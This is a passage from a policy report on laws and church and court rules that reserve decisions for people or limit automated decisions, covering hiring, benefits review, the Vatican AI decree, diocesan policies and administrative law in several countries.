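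Member states were unenthusiastic about the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations on February 20, and in March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the changes appeared to have been removed from the Council's draft. As of spring 2026, the Commission's proposal had not become law and Article 22 kept its original wording. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that legislators had separated the changes to the EU's AI Act from the rest of the package because of an approaching deadline, so progress on the AI Act doesn't mean that Article 22 has changed.

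### Adding a reviewer to leave the rule

All these thresholds depend on what people do with the software's output, so employers can avoid them at little expense. In the example of the 490 unread files, the recruiter could open each one for 15 seconds, click "reject", and finish in about two hours. The company could then report that a person reviewed every application. Spending five minutes on each file would take about 41 hours, but people outside the company couldn't tell which kind of review she had done.

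Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. The main finding of its report, *Recruitment rewired* (March 31, 2026), is that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. Most of those employers believed they were only using decision support. They told the ICO that hiring managers checked the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates with low scores.

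The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also rejects the argument that human involvement in designing the scoring is enough, because the designers finished long before these candidates applied.

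The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation, so "many" can't be used to estimate a rate for British employers. Volunteers may well be more careful than average, which would make the finding more worrying. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British human resources and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that the regulator ordered some employers to fix their practices, and that 16 companies had acted on its recommendations.

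An employer can also legitimately leave the rule's scope by having a recruiter properly read every file. The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The problem arises when an employer does neither but documents its decisions as if a person had been meaningfully involved.

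When the CPPA narrowed its definition, several commenters argued that influential systems would escape oversight with minimal human involvement, and that businesses had already used this strategy to get around Local Law 144. Others asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency declined to change the text. It replied that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage" and that a reviewer who must analyze the output necessarily needs the time to do it.

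That reading of the regulations seems right, since a recruiter who spends 15 seconds on a file has not analyzed it. But the company is the first to judge whether its own reviewer did enough, and a rejected applicant can't see how long anyone spent on her file. The agency would have to ask for records, which is much easier if the rule already requires businesses to keep them. US federal agencies face a similar temptation because they can conclude that a system's output is not a "principal basis" for a decision. Canada's federal directive largely avoids this problem by covering systems that merely assist an official.

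New York City's experience suggests that when employers decide for themselves whether a law covers them and few people check, outsiders can't tell who is complying. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires from users of certain automated hiring tools. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't tell which of the other employers had broken the law, which used no such tool, and which had decided that their recruiters' involvement meant the law didn't cover them. An employer that considers itself outside the law doesn't have to publish its reasons.

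New York City also had trouble identifying potential violations of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144. In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. They examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its reviews.

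These are possible breaches in a small group of companies, not a violation rate for the city. Still, the difference between 17 and 1 suggests that the inspections missed possible breaches. The likely cause appears in a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reports that the department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post their audits. Relying on complaints does little to fix this, because applicants who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to complain. The department has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

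### Why case selection often escapes

An institution doesn't even need a nominal reviewer if its software acts before anything that the law treats as a decision. For example, in November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, in which officials check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. Staff still decide each case, and the department told IBTimes UK that the model does not determine whether anyone's payments change or stop.

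This use of machine learning is recent. In December 2024, a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to choose cases for these reviews (Western 2024, *Universal Credit*). The department did use simpler automation. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes a unit that found cases by matching data from different sources.

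By March 2025, about 6,000 staff were carrying out the reviews and the department had reviewed 1.15 million claims, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a report from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The share of claims that were incorrect was lower than the department had expected. If the Administrative Fairness Lab's error rate of 21 percent held for all of those claims, roughly 900,000 reviews found no payment error. Most of these reviews predate the model, so they don't show how well it selects claims.

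Selection affects claimants before any official reaches a conclusion. According to the Lab's account in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, which can mean searching for documents that are years old, and they risk losing the benefit if they fail. That is a serious threat to someone who lives on Universal Credit, even if her claim is correct.

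The department can reasonably argue that British law doesn't treat the selection as an automated decision, because a request for documents doesn't change a claimant's entitlement and a person makes any later decision to change it. The department also says the model helps officials prioritize cases. That might count as human involvement in the selection too, though it would depend on whether officials ever decline to review a claim the model selects.

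The reasoning in the SCHUFA case helps claimants less than one might expect. The court could treat a credit score as the decision because a poor score nearly always led to a refused loan. Selecting a claim for review usually leads to no change. If only 21 percent of reviews find an error, officials are clearly not following the selection when they decide the case. As a result, the more innocent people a selection model sends to review, the harder it is for them to argue that the model made the decision.

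Claimants have a better argument if they treat the review itself as the significant effect. They can then say that the decision put a particular person through two weeks of searching for papers under threat of losing her income, and that this is significant even if she keeps her benefit. A court could accept this, but it would have to regard an investigation as comparable to a refused loan or a lost job. It might worry that the same reasoning would cover every tax audit and customs inspection that a computer selects.

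The department treats flags from banks in much the same way. In October 2026 it began requiring banks to flag accounts that may break certain benefit rules. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* describes a flag as a reason for further enquiries, not a sign of wrongdoing. That is a sensible instruction to officials, but it also means that rules covering only decisions don't apply to the flag.

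Hiring law handles selection somewhat better because being passed over usually ends an applicant's chances. Local Law 144 names the screening of candidates as one of the decisions it covers, so an employer can't argue that the real decision comes later, at the interview. A benefits agency or a church that hands out aid could likewise require a person to make any decision to refuse aid, and also to look at a family's file before anyone asks the family to prove its income again.

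## Pastoral, moral and judicial decisions reserved for people

Whether hiring and privacy laws apply depends mostly on how large a part software played in a decision. Some churches and courts instead bar software from making certain kinds of judgments, however accurate it is. Under such a rule, a model that had correctly predicted a court's last 1,000 verdicts still could not decide the next case. The justification usually concerns who is entitled to judge a person or who must answer for the judgment, so better software does little to weaken it.

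The effect of these rules depends heavily on their wording. If a church forbids software to "make" moral decisions, for example, a pastor may still ask a chatbot what he should do.

### Vatican City's decree

The most detailed example comes from Vatican City. Its guidelines on AI, the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), took effect on January 1, 2025, under Decree No. DCCII. Article 1 applies them to the Governorate (the state's civil administration), its staff and contractors, and the state's courts. They do not govern dioceses or the offices through which the pope runs the worldwide Church, so they resemble a government's rules for its civil service more than a church's rules for its priests.

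Article 12, the strictest provision, lets courts use AI only to organize and simplify their work and to search case law and legal scholarship. Only the magistrate may interpret the law, weigh the facts and evidence, or adopt any measure.

The article restricts decision support as well as final decisions. If a museum employee is tried for stealing from the ticket office, for example, the court may use software to schedule the hearings and find earlier theft cases, but not to assess which of two witnesses is more believable, even if the judge writes the verdict herself.

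Summaries are a harder case. If the prosecutor files 4,000 pages of bank records, software that condenses them to ten simplifies the judge's work but also affects which payments she notices. Legal research raises a similar problem, because a language model asked for precedents will usually also explain what they mean. A cautious judge would use the tool to find documents and then read them herself.

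Article 10, on administrative procedures, is looser. Offices may use AI to simplify procedures and shorten waiting times, as long as it only supports their work. A person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for any measure that involved AI. The article also requires a regulatory impact report beforehand and another six months after the new rules take effect. The later report covers effects on the Vatican's legal system, so it might not examine how people were affected.

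Article 11, on personnel, requires selection procedures that use AI to be transparent and to prevent discrimination, and it bars the AI from limiting the decision-making power of the managers in charge of staff. Antonino Intersimone, the Governorate's director of information systems, sums this up as "Technology proposes; human beings decide" in *From the Heart of the State* (Governorate of Vatican City State, 2025).

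That summary allows a lot of automation. If software ranks 300 applicants for museum guard jobs and the manager reads only the top 20 files, she keeps her authority because she could have read the rest. The article protects the manager's authority more clearly than it protects an applicant's interest in having someone read the application. Article 6 gives doctors similar protection and requires the health service to tell patients when it uses AI.

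Article 4 bans seven practices. Some have little to do with decisions, such as harmful subliminal manipulation and AI that shuts out people with disabilities. Two of the bans could apply to a scoring system. One covers general inferences about people that have discriminatory effects, and the other covers processing data in ways that create social inequality and degrade human dignity. Their scope is unclear, since any ranking of applicants treats people unequally. The last item bans any use of AI that conflicts with the guidelines, so a court that let software weigh evidence would break article 4 as well as article 12.

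Some accounts make the decree sound broader than it is. Nicolás Sans, Zamora García and Fernández Tamames (2025) write in *La inteligencia artificial en el estado de la Ciudad del Vaticano* that it prohibits any use of AI that replaces human autonomy in "judicial or moral" decisions. Article 12 supports the judicial part, but neither it nor article 4 mentions moral decisions.

Article 14 sets up a commission of five officials: two from the legal office, two from the information systems department and one from security and civil protection. They serve three-year terms, give opinions on proposed systems, monitor those in use and report on their effects every six months. The commission can advise against a system, but its listed duties do not include blocking one. All five members work for the administration they monitor, so the commission does not provide the independent oversight that Pope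 Leo later called for.

The commission also has to draft the laws that put the guidelines into practice. Article 15 required the state to adopt these laws within twelve months, by January 1, 2026. In mid-January 2025, the Governorate of Vatican City State's *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* described them as still to come. The drafting apparently started late. The Governorate's undated *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence* names Sister Raffaella Petrini as the president who chose the members, and she took office only in March 2025.

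As of September 2026, the Governorate's page of AI news listed the commission's appointment and several conferences, but no implementing law. The state could have published one in its register of laws without announcing it there. If none exists, courts can still follow article 12 as it stands. But article 13, on security, contains almost nothing except a promise of a later regulation, so only the general principles would restrain police use of AI.

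### What church policies forbid

Church policies written for pastors and parish staff tend to be shorter and less legalistic. In August 2026 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, compared the policies that several American dioceses had published. The Diocese of Orange, in California, and the Archdiocese of Denver come closest to reserving certain kinds of decisions for people. Orange forbids using AI to "make moral, ethical, or theological decisions", and Denver forbids "relying on AI for moral, pastoral, or theological decisions".

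Denver's rule against relying on AI for a decision covers more cases than Orange's rule against letting AI make the decision, but it is harder to enforce. Suppose a pastor must decide whether a man with an old fraud conviction may help run the parish food bank. In Orange, he could ask a chatbot for a recommendation and then decide for himself, because the chatbot would not have made the decision. In Denver, he would break the rule if he relied on the recommendation, though nobody else could easily tell whether he had.

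Both dioceses also protect personal contact. Orange does not let AI replace people in tasks that need empathy, spiritual guidance or moral discernment, such as spiritual direction and preparation for the sacraments. This rule would apply even when no one has a decision to make. For example, a chatbot could not take a priest's place in talking with a widow about her grief, even if it gave excellent advice.

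Other dioceses rely on human review. Paterson, in New Jersey, does not allow AI to make "final decisions without human oversight". Read literally, the rule allows software to make final decisions if somebody oversees it, so a supervisor who checks a batch of results once a week might satisfy it. Los Angeles requires users to check AI output for accuracy and does not accept AI as a replacement for human discernment.

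Employees of the diocese of Biloxi, in Mississippi, need their supervisor's express permission to use AI at all. They may not use it to write a first draft, and they must label work that it helped them produce. Orange has one of the clearest bans on automated moral decisions but is among the most relaxed dioceses about writing, and it allows AI for bulletins, podcasts, chatbots and even planning worship services. Counting restrictions would therefore be a poor way to judge which diocese better protects a parishioner from being judged by software.

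The AI guidance of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints focuses on spiritual preparation and advice. Its *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced a new General Handbook section, 38.8.47, on December 16, 2025. Members may use AI for research, editing and translation, but it cannot replace the individual work and spiritual guidance that go into talks, lessons, prayers and blessings. Leaders should not rely on it to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters. Under the full text, which LDS365 reproduces, members should also verify what AI produces.

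A leader can't satisfy this rule by checking the AI's financial advice more carefully. The handbook suggests that members who need more than spiritual guidance may be better served by competent professionals. Paterson similarly allows AI to give legal, medical and counseling advice only with "proper professional involvement". The reason here seems to be that pastors lack the expertise to catch mistakes, so these limits are partly about accuracy.

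The Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission took a more favorable view of decision support in a 2019 statement of principles published with other evangelical leaders. The signers approved of using AI to inform moral decisions, since it can process data better than people can, but denied that anyone may hand over moral responsibility to it, because God will judge people and not their tools. A Baptist pastor could therefore consult a chatbot about the food bank volunteer as long as he treated the decision as his own.

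In Switzerland, the Catholic bishops' conference and Protestant, Christian Catholic and evangelical bodies jointly published the guidelines *Humanity in the Digital Age* in 2026. The guidelines express less concern about powerful machines than about people giving up their freedom and responsibility for convenience, according to The Pillar. They warn that sermons and lessons lose depth when preachers and teachers delegate the preparation without thinking.

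The churches also used AI to prepare this document. The Pillar ran it through several AI detectors, which indicated heavy AI involvement. Such detectors make mistakes, but the bishops' conference confirmed that it had used AI on purpose. AI tools helped with the initial research and analysis of existing church and secular statements. A working group then revised and developed the "original framework" and took in more than 200 comments. AI helped again with final editing and translation. The conference's spokesperson said that people did the theological reflection, chose the positions and took full responsibility for the text.

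That account is consistent with the guidelines, which allow AI to support human work, and it shows how much that support can include. Whoever analyzes the existing statements influences which questions a committee discusses, and 200 comments on a draft may not bring back an issue the draft left out. If AI wrote any of the original framework, Biloxi's ban on AI first drafts would have prohibited that. The Swiss approach depends on how thoroughly the working group reconsidered what it started with, which only its members know.

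### How church authority affects adoption

A church's structure affects how quickly a rule reaches its congregations. The Latter-day Saint handbook guides local leaders everywhere, so one update in December 2025 gave all of them the same policy. Each Baptist congregation governs itself, so the Southern Baptist commission's statement is advice that a congregation may adopt, rewrite or ignore.

Pope Leo's encyclical on AI is addressed to all Catholics, but each bishop sets the rules for his own staff. Three months after the encyclical appeared, The Pillar found that few American dioceses had published an AI policy, though some were writing one. Catholics in neighboring dioceses may therefore receive the same teaching about human judgment but have very different protection when a parish office handles their requests.

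The Holy See, the Church's central government, was also at an early stage. Pope Leo set up a commission on AI across several departments in May 2026, with the Governorate as an observer, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV*. Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting* reports that members broadly agreed at the first meeting, on June 17, that Holy See institutions needed to coordinate and share information about their own use of AI.

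A central authority can act quickly and still fail to follow up. Nicolás Sans and colleagues praise Vatican City for bringing its decree into force about two weeks after signing it, much faster than the European Union did with its AI law. But there is no sign that the state met its deadline for the implementing laws.

A centralized church can also build its own tools. Since March 2025, readers of the Latter-day Saint handbook have been able to ask an AI search assistant questions, according to Church News' *Update to General Handbook includes guidance on use of artificial intelligence*. A local leader might use it to look up the rules on helping a member with rent. The assistant doesn't decide the request, but if it retrieves the wrong rule, the member could be wrongly denied help.

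### Hiring, discipline, aid and church courts

Most of these policies cover writing, advice and private information. They contain much less about decisions that can leave someone without a job or a home, probably because dioceses wrote them for employees who were already using chatbots, not for offices that were buying software to score people.

Article 11 of the Vatican decree expressly covers hiring, but none of the diocesan rules that The Pillar describes does. A school in Paterson that rejected teachers automatically would break that diocese's rule on final decisions unless someone oversaw the process. In Orange or Denver, an applicant would have to argue that the hiring decision is a moral or pastoral one, which seems plausible for a religion teacher but much less so for an accountant.

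The diocesan policies also come closest to regulating judgments about individuals in their rules for schools. Biloxi does not let teachers use AI to determine whether a student's work was AI-generated. This rule prevents teachers from using software to decide that a student cheated, or at least as evidence of it, and protects students from the same unreliable detectors that The Pillar used on the Swiss document. Los Angeles lets teachers use AI for grading if they leave out anything that identifies the student. This protects the student's privacy, but the grade may still depend on the software.

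Church discipline gets little direct attention. Latter-day Saint leaders can hold a membership council, a hearing that may restrict or withdraw a person's membership. Section 38.8.47 doesn't mention these councils, but it says leaders should seek divine inspiration in their duties. Letting software choose the outcome would be hard to reconcile with that. A leader could probably still use software to summarize the case if the church managed the tool.

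Confidentiality rules may in practice limit algorithmic decisions more than the statements about moral judgment do, because software can't judge a person whose file it never receives. Biloxi bars AI systems from financial data and the content of confidential meetings, so a parish there could not easily have a chatbot assess a family's request for money. The Latter-day Saint rule is narrower. It keeps members' personal data out of AI tools that the church neither provides nor manages, so it would still allow the church to build its own system to assess members.

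A scoring system would be most useful to a church in handling aid, but a mistake there could also do the most harm. *An Exciting and Fearsome Tool*, Catholic Charities USA's guide for its network's local agencies, lists client intake, case management and human resources among the areas where AI may help. The guide is explicitly not prescriptive and is meant to raise questions for managers. It quotes Pope Francis' view that decision-making must always be left to people, warns staff about automation bias and holds human decision-makers responsible for results. But it has no explicit rule about who must decide an application for aid.

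Suppose an agency can pay one month's rent for 20 families and 60 apply. It buys a model that uses past evictions, among other data, to predict which families will still be in their homes a year later. The guide says agencies should not use AI that profiles clients "solely on their past behavior", because people can change. A model that combined past evictions with current income would comply, yet a mother evicted five years ago might still rank 21st because of that eviction and get no help. The agency's staff would have to notice the problem and decide for themselves that it conflicts with the guide's emphasis on mercy.

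The guide gives agencies good material for a stricter policy. It quotes the American bishops' warning to Congress that automated systems for job screening and public benefits can reinforce bias and leave out human considerations. It also recommends consulting employees before adopting AI. Based on these principles, an agency could adopt a short rule that lets software put applications in order but requires a caseworker to read the file and talk to the family before refusing help. An agency in a diocese like Orange or Denver should also check whether the diocesan policy applies to it, since some Catholic Charities agencies are diocesan departments and others are separate corporations.

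Church tribunals, which hear marriage annulment requests and other cases, fall outside the Vatican decree because article 1 covers only the state's courts. They have an older safeguard in canon 1608 of the Catholic Church's 1983 legal code, which requires a judge to reach moral certainty from the evidence and to weigh that evidence according to conscience. A tribunal that issued a model's verdict would violate this requirement however accurate the model was, because no judge would have reached that certainty. It is less clear whether a judge could reach it by reading a machine's summary of the testimony, since the canon doesn't specify how closely he must read the originals.

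### Courts outside the Church

Secular courts have adopted similar limits for different reasons. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, India, issued a policy that forbids judges and staff in the state's district courts to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment under any circumstances. The court reasons that judges are fully responsible for what they decide, so the ban would stand even if the software were usually right.

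Kerala's policy is more practical than the Vatican's on uses of AI other than deciding cases. Staff may use only approved tools. Judges or qualified translators must check machine translations, courts must record each use of AI and how a person verified the output, and violations can lead to disciplinary action. Article 12 of the Vatican decree has no comparable record-keeping rule. Without one, a defendant who suspected that a court had used software to weigh the evidence would have little proof.

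Later in 2025, however, the Kerala High Court told trial courts to use a speech-recognition tool to take down witness testimony. If the tool transcribes "I didn't sign" as "I did sign", a judge who makes her own finding may still base it on a false record. That risk hardly justifies going back to slow handwritten notes, but it is a good reason to have someone check the transcript while the witness is still in the room.

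The guidance for judges in England and Wales, first published in December 2023, lists summarizing text as a potentially useful task for AI but advises judges against using it for legal analysis or for research they can't verify. The Vatican, by contrast, expressly allows legal research and is strictest about facts and evidence. The English advice on research is largely a response to chatbots' tendency to invent cases, so more reliable tools would weaken the reason for it, but they wouldn't affect the Vatican's rule on evidence.

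In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an insurer must cover an autistic boy's treatment without charging the usual fees, and he included answers from ChatGPT in his decision. Colombia's Constitutional Court held in 2024 that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning. It let the ruling stand because it found that the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot.

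The distinction makes sense, but judges can satisfy it through the order in which they write things down. A judge who asked the chatbot first and then built an argument around its answer could produce much the same text. Kerala's usage records would help somewhat, because they could show when a judge opened the tool, though not whether it changed her mind.

### Where a moral decision begins

Moral decisions are harder to identify than court judgments, so a church that bans automating them faces the objection that its rule has no clear boundary. Almost every decision about a person has a moral side, including who gets a parking space near the church door. If staff read the rule broadly, they can't use software for a waiting list. If they read it narrowly, it covers only questions such as whether lying is ever right, which parish offices seldom have to settle. Employees can also call the same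 task administrative or moral depending on whether they want software to do it.

Suppose a parish school has five scholarships and twelve families apply. The principal decides that income will count for 70 percent of the score and the number of children for 30 percent, and a spreadsheet calculates the scores and selects the recipients. Choosing the weights was a moral decision, and a person made it. Someone who favors automation could argue that this satisfies the rule reserving moral decisions for people, since only arithmetic remains.

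If that argument always worked, the ban would prohibit very little, because people choose the aims of almost every system. The ban's defenders have to claim that applying a standard to a particular family can also take moral judgment. Sometimes it clearly does. A father who lost his job last week will look well off if the score uses last year's tax return, and someone has to see that the formula is unfair to him. But most of the twelve families may have no such problem, so the claim is a better reason to have a person look for exceptions than to score every application by hand.

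Defenders can also reply that vague words are common in rules and do little harm if someone has the authority to interpret them. Employers apply bans on "inappropriate" conduct even though they argue about borderline cases. Some cases are also clear. Under Catholic law, only a priest can absolve sins, and no one would call that administrative. Orange has an AI council that oversees its policy and could settle doubtful cases. A small congregation usually has no such body, so the person who wants to use the software may also decide whether the rule applies.

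Naming the reserved decisions would usually work better than a general phrase such as "moral decisions". Article 12 of the Vatican decree names the steps that belong to the judge, without using the word "moral", and most people could tell whether a given use of an algorithm breaks it. A church could reserve decisions to refuse aid, expel a student, dismiss an employee or remove someone from membership. A list will miss some cases, so the church might also keep the general phrase and ask staff to raise any unlisted use before they begin. Governments that want to avoid moral vocabulary altogether sometimes test whether the law leaves the official a choice.

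## Limits based on discretion and type of software

A city sells residents' parking permits to anyone who lives in the zone and pays the fee. Software can look up the address in the population register and confirm the payment, and two careful officials with the same file would agree. The city also runs a hardship fund, from which it may pay up to €1,000 to someone in "special circumstances". A family whose kitchen burned down probably qualifies. It is less clear whether a man who spent his savings visiting his dying sister abroad qualifies, and if he does, someone still has to decide how much to pay him.

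Some governments let agencies automate decisions that require no discretion, such as issuing a permit, but not decisions that do, such as awarding a grant. Others let software make decisions alone only if people control its rules.

### Germany and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act took effect on January 1, 2017, according to the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling. It allows an agency to issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Discretion means that the law lets the official choose the outcome. A margin of judgment is the freedom to decide whether a vague legal term fits the facts, with courts checking only for serious mistakes, as when examiners grade an oral exam.

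The parking permit passes this test if a legal provision authorizes the automation. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* is such a provision for notices about the German broadcasting fee, and it repeats both exclusions. The hardship grant fails the test because the word "may" gives the city discretion over whether to pay.

Suppose the law instead entitled everyone in special circumstances to exactly €500. The city would no longer have discretion. It would probably have no margin of judgment either, because German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague term like "special circumstances" means. Section 35a would then let a legislature authorize software to judge whether the man's trip counts, although that question would take as much thought as before.

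The main safeguard is in section 24 of the same act. An agency that automates decisions must still consider facts an applicant supplies if they matter to her case and the automated process would have missed them. In practice, the agency needs a place on the form for such facts and an official who reads them.

Most German states have copied section 35a, according to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024). Tax and social security agencies work under a looser test, which lets them automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can supply such a reason by filling in the field for unusual facts on her return.

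Finland's rules, in force since May 1, 2023, limit which decisions software can make and what type of software can make them. According to the legal researcher Hirvonen (2023), the government's bill covered only "rule-based" automation and only decisions made entirely by software. The transport agency Traficom says it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

In Finland, software may decide a case if no part of it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The second option makes the Finnish rule more flexible than the German one. For example, an official could read the hardship application and record that the circumstances are special, and the software could then calculate the amount from a fixed table and send the letter. The Finnish registry office, PRH, distinguishes this from decision support, where the system prepares a draft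 and an official finalizes it.

Finnish agencies must also tell people when software has resolved their case. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains that a person can seek an administrative review of an automated refusal. It adds that the agency adopts a separate decision for each type of matter it automates, stating the grounds and the applicable laws.

Since January 1, 2024, Finnish Customs has been able to resolve a request for review automatically if the decision grants what the customer asked for. An official must issue any decision that refuses or departs from the request.

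### France and algorithms that rewrite their rules

In 2018 the French parliament allowed agencies to base decisions about individuals on an algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation, and that nobody could know in advance which rules a self-learning algorithm would apply. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), but interpreted it as placing strict limits on such decisions.

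The Council did not bar algorithms from making discretionary decisions. It accepted that an algorithm may assess a person's situation by itself, provided that it applies rules and criteria the agency defined beforehand. On that reasoning, a French city could automate its hardship grants by publishing a points system.

Three conditions considerably limit when an agency may decide by algorithm alone. First, the decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the agency must explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request. If secrecy rules prevent that explanation, the agency may not rely on the algorithm alone. Second, the person must be able to appeal to the agency, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. Third, the software may not use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. This would exclude many hardship applications, because applicants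 often write about an illness.

The Council added that an agency must understand its algorithm well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. An agency therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

This rule does not ban all machine learning. A model that an agency trains, tests and then freezes does not revise anything while in use, and the Council's wording also leaves room for revisions that the agency approves. The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle, since an agency often can't say why a learned model produced a particular refusal.

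A rewrite of the statute moved these rules to article 47 in 2019. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it does not mention the algorithm. The restrictions still apply only when an algorithm decides alone. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) concerns a students' union that wanted universities to disclose the algorithms they used to sort applicants. The Council treated the algorithms as aids to admissions panels, which had to assess each applicant's merits themselves. It required universities to publish their criteria afterward, but not the algorithms.

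### When an official-looking letter is not a decision

All these rules rest on the assumption that software can produce a legally recognized decision. An Australian tax case shows why a statute may be needed for software's output to count as one.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, which the law allowed on several grounds, among them "special circumstances" that made a waiver fair and reasonable. An official, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with Pintarich by phone and, according to his notes, Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered being told that once he paid, it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing so he could show his bank.

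Celantano typed some figures into a template for bulk letters and did not read the result. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 if it was paid by January 30, 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on that date. The tax office later demanded about A$345,000 more.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges on the appeal sided with the tax office. They agreed that the letter naturally read as an offer to settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The two judges accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such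 cases would be rare.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the legal concept of a decision had to reflect how agencies now make decisions, often without human thought. He would have considered whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether people outside it would take the letter for a decision. He warned that otherwise an agency could disown what it had sent by saying its official had meant something else. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, and pointed out that the bank had relied on the letter too.

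The High Court declined to hear a further appeal on October 17, 2018, because it saw too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

Kerr's approach seems better for people who deal with agencies, because a taxpayer can read a letter but cannot check what an official was thinking. The majority's approach could also hurt the agencies. If a decision needs a mental process, a debt notice that no official considered might not be a decision either, and the agency might be unable to enforce it. The court did not have to settle that question, because Celantano had not made up his mind and the tax office had not set up a system to decide in his place.

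### Australia's reforms

Parliament can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as a particular official's decision. By 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions allowing computers to make decisions, many without safeguards, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to a Senate committee.

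The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who prepare bills, now treats express legislative authority as necessary whenever a system itself makes a decision under a statute. The bill must also name, by position, a person with ultimate responsibility. Under the note, agencies should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating anything that involves discretion or evaluation. Its examples include deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person and whether to begin an investigation, so the advice also applies to some decisions about which cases to investigate.

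In 2026, however, the government proposed a bill that would let software exercise discretion and make evaluative judgments in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled Australians' support. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. They noted that every example of automation in the government's explanatory memorandum involved rejecting a claim. Under the bill, only the agency's chief executive could replace a wrong automated decision, and she could not delegate that task. The government called human oversight of the final decision an appropriate check, but the bill did not require it.

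The House of Representatives then added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026). The department's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) still mentions the operating procedures that the original bill required for evaluative decisions, so the power to automate those decisions seems to remain. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no Senate amendments on automation. Parliament passed the bill on August 19.

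Brennan and colleagues would bar software from exercising discretion unless doing so clearly benefits the person concerned. They argue that simple systems force unusual cases into fixed categories, and that AI relies on patterns and can rarely assess an individual's circumstances with any nuance. They also quote the New South Wales Ombudsman, who gives a reason that holds up better as language models improve. If a statute gives an official a choice and the software prevents her from making it, the agency is not complying with the statute, however good the results are.

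Australia still has no general law on automated decision-making. The royal commission on Robodebt called for a consistent legal framework in 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarizes a consultation on one that closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September, though bills from individual members seldom become law in Australia. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, along with a right to fast review.

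### Judgment hidden in the rules

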